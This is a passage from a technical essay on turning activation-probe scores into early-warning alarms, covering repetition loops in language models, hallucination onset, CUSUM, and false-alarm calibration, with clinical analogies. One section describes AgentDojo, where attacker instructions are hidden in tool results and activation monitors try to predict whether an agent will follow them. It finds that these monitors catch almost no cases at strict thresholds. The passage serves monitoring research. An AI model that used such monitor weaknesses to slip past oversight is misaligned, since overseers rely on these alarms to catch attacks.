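Requiring consecutive steps helped less than one might expect. The researchers also trained adapted probes, which come with small adjustments to the layers below them and need a second pass through those layers. On Llama, raising the requirement from 1 to 64 tokens increased the share of the last 256 tokens that the adapted probe flagged from 49% to 68%. But the share of flagged loops in which its first alarm came before the onset fell from 66% to 64%. The longer requirement came with a lower threshold, which flagged more tokens, but the alarm had to wait for a full run.

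Adaptation itself had a similar effect at the same layer on Apertus. It raised the share of flagged tokens in that window from 19% to 52%, but the share of loops with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the added flags came more than a thousand tokens before the loop. They could be an early sign that the response will fail, but healthy responses also get more flags as they get longer, and loops on Apertus and Llama usually begin after a healthy response would have ended. Part of the warning may therefore come from length alone.

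### New sources and unused budgets

A separate test used two kinds of prompt that appeared nowhere else, competitive programming and medical reasoning. With the thresholds unchanged, the ordinary probes' first alarm came before the onset in 46% of flagged loops on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral, well below the earlier figures.

The false-alarm rate also fell to 0.3% on all three models, far below the 5% allowed. On familiar prompts with a 1% limit, the probes had given early warning of 43%, 18% and 8% of flagged loops, slightly less than on the new prompts and with more false alarms. The old threshold may have been too strict for the new material. Resetting it on healthy responses from the new sources would show how much of the loss came from the threshold, and would require no examples of loops.

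The adapted probes did better on the new sources overall, but their results varied widely. On Llama, one probe gave early warning of 95% of programming loops but only 2% of medical ones. On Mistral, the share of loops detected early depended heavily on the random starting point of training. It averaged 73% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. An alarm that works on average can fail almost completely for one kind of sequence, so results should be broken down by source, hospital or patient group.

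### Adding up small rises

A score may rise too little to cross a threshold at any one step but stay elevated for many. The cumulative-sum method (CUSUM), long used in factory quality control, adds up this evidence. With $z_t$ as the score at step $t$,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ lies halfway between the average scores before and after the change, so that the sum tends to fall in normal conditions and rise afterward. The reset at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

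If scores average 0 normally and 1 before an event, $k$ is 0.5. The scores 0.8, 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3 then produce sums of 0.3, 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.8. With a limit $h$ of 1.5, the alarm goes off at the fifth step, although no single score was remarkable. A rule that requires consecutive high scores would restart its count after every dip, whereas here a dip only lowers the sum. The analyst sets $h$ using event-free sequences, as with an ordinary threshold.

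The method suits level scores better than difference scores. With a lag of one step and no allowance, the method's sum of difference scores equals the current level minus the lowest level so far, so it contains no information beyond the level curve.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested cumulative sums on language-model responses in which people had marked hallucinations, or unsupported claims. Of the 2,700 test responses, 943 contained at least one hallucination. The inputs were 33 features of the text and the model's token probabilities, not activations. The paper also studied detection rather than early warning, and measured success by the number of tokens between the start of the hallucination and the alarm.

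Theory sets a lower limit on this delay. If an analyst allows one false alarm per $\gamma$ tokens on average, and each token after the change supplies an average amount of evidence $D$, the shortest possible average delay is approximately

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}.$$

Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5 for these features. $D$ is the average logarithm of the ratio of the features' likelihood after the change to their likelihood before it. With $\gamma = 100$, the limit is 1.3 tokens. The best detector, a recurrent network with a cumulative sum, took 11.5 tokens to detect the change, compared with 30.8 for a linear classifier that classified each token separately.

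Most of this improvement came from a better score for each token. A nonlinear classifier with no memory reduced the delay to 17.9 tokens, and adding a cumulative sum cut it by another 4.5, about a quarter of the improvement. This suggests that for concept scores, improving the direction will often matter more than refining the alarm rule.

These delays cover only the hallucinations that a detector caught. The recurrent network, which was the fastest, caught only 24%, compared with 31% for the linear classifier and 40% for the nonlinear one. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay of all the tokens left in the response, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a high rate when a response has about 120 tokens. If alarms were independent, about 70% of error-free responses would trigger at least one.

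An earlier system, by Duan and colleagues (2026), used cumulative sums of activation-based scores to predict repetition loops. According to De Negri and colleagues, the system caught 64 to 76% of loops before the repetition started, with lead times above 1,300 tokens but false-positive rates of 24 to 34%. Half of the test responses contained loops. If 8% did, only about one alarm in five would be correct, even with the highest detection rate and the lowest false-positive rate.

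### A monitor that ranks well and catches nothing

Event-free sequences with very high scores determine the threshold but have little influence on AUROC. If 8% of event-free sequences score above every sequence with an event and the other 92% score below every one, the AUROC is 0.92, because a sequence with an event outranks a randomly chosen event-free sequence 92% of the time. But a threshold that allows only 5% false alarms is higher than the score of every sequence with an event, so the alarm detects no events.

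*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result. AgentDojo tests the security of language-model agents by hiding an attacker's instructions in tool results. Gao monitored a Qwen agent's activations just after it received such a result and before its next action, to predict whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task.

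A monitor that averaged activations over the whole input ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt carried out the attack, and with a 10% limit it caught four.

The two figures are not fully comparable because the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection rate is for cases of ten. A case counts as a false alarm if even one safe attempt exceeds the threshold, which makes the task harder. The monitor was also a secondary analysis, and there were only 38 cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%. The main monitor, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 for cases and caught two of the 38, so poor detection at a strict threshold was not limited to one way of averaging.

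### How many event-free sequences are enough

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms in a small sample may give many more in use. The safest choice within a sample of $m$ event-free sequences is to place the threshold at the highest score any of them reached. This fails if the whole sample happens to lie below the level that 5% of all event-free sequences exceed. For independent sequences, the probability of that is $0.95^m$. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, an analyst needs

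$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

so at least 59 independent event-free units, as Gao points out. A budget of 10% needs 29, and one of 1% needs 299. Many hours from one patient, or many attempts at one task, count as a single unit.

With exactly 59 units, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, which may be so high that the alarm catches few events. More units allow a lower threshold with the same confidence. Gao could use the second-highest score with 100 units and the twelfth-highest with 372.

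In another of Gao's tests, on agents that operate business software through a browser, activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.87. But the 23 independent event-free units were too few to certify a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm budget. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, so its false-alarm rate was zero.

Enough data can't guarantee the false-alarm rate if conditions change. In the AgentDojo test, the main monitor's threshold for a 10% budget produced false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 19%. Gao calculated that the probability of so many false alarms would be 0.0017 if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. A hospital that adopts a threshold from elsewhere, or changes how often it orders blood tests, could see a similar increase. Anyone who runs such an alarm needs to keep counting false alarms while it is in use.

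### What a concept score has to beat

A model computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the future that the input lacks. Gao states this formally. If $O$ is everything the model has read, $A = f(O)$ is the activation and $Y$ is the event, then

$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that knowing $A$ adds to what $O$ already reveals about $Y$. Any alarm rule based on the activation could in principle be rewritten as a rule based on the input. A concept score for a patient therefore contains nothing about the coming injury that is missing from the medical record up to that hour.

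Activations may still be more useful in practice than the raw record. A network trained on thousands of patients may have combined scattered entries into a form that a linear classifier can learn to use from a hundred examples, while a new classifier trained on the raw record would need far more data. A score that reuses the model's existing activations also takes almost no extra computation. An analyst can test these efficiency advantages only by comparing the score with methods that use the same input.

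In two of Gao's four tests, activations passed such a comparison. In the first, which involved recognizing high-stakes requests, a word-based classifier caught 38% with a 5% budget, an activation-based classifier caught 50%, and a combination of the two caught 64%. In the second, which involved predicting whether a model would refuse a request, activations caught 72%, compared with 61% for a baseline that combined word features with forecasts from a larger language model. In AgentDojo, the activation monitor and the text-based baseline each caught two of the 38 cases with the 5% budget.

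PREWARN's comparison is less demanding, because none of its rival methods was trained. A classifier trained on the text, with the same labels as the probe, might have learned to recognize the kinds of response that tend to loop. Without that comparison, the results show that activations can provide an early warning, but not that an analyst needs activations to get one.

The first baselines for a concept score are random alarms and a rule based only on elapsed time. The next are simple signals that are already visible, such as a rising creatinine level for kidney injury or the number of failed tests for a programming agent. A harder baseline is a model trained directly on the raw input, with the same examples and the same time cutoff. Each baseline should have the same false-alarm rate as the concept score on the same event-free sequences. In a hospital, the comparison should also use only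 the hours before staff respond, given how the Epic Sepsis Model performed in those hours.

The model's own output is the most important baseline to compare with probes, because it is already available. The loop probes outperformed an alarm based on the model's confidence in each next token, averaged over a window of recent tokens. Confidence rises when a model enters a loop, but mainly once the repetition is under way, so this alarm first fired before the onset in only 8 to 12% of flagged loops.

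For the kidney network, the baseline is the hourly risk estimate. To test whether a concept score adds anything to it, an analyst would set both alarm thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate and compare the times of the first alarms for each injury. If the concept score triggers the earlier alarm in 20 of 100 injuries and the risk estimate does in 60, the concept score is the worse alarm overall, but it might still help in those 20 cases.

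Combining the two alarms would show whether the concept score adds to the risk estimate, as long as the combined alarm also goes off in only 5% of event-free patients. Two alarms that each go off in 5% of these patients could together go off in up to 10%, so both thresholds have to rise until the total is back at 5%. The concept score improves the warning only if the combined alarm then detects more injuries, or detects them earlier, than the risk estimate alone does at the same 5% rate.
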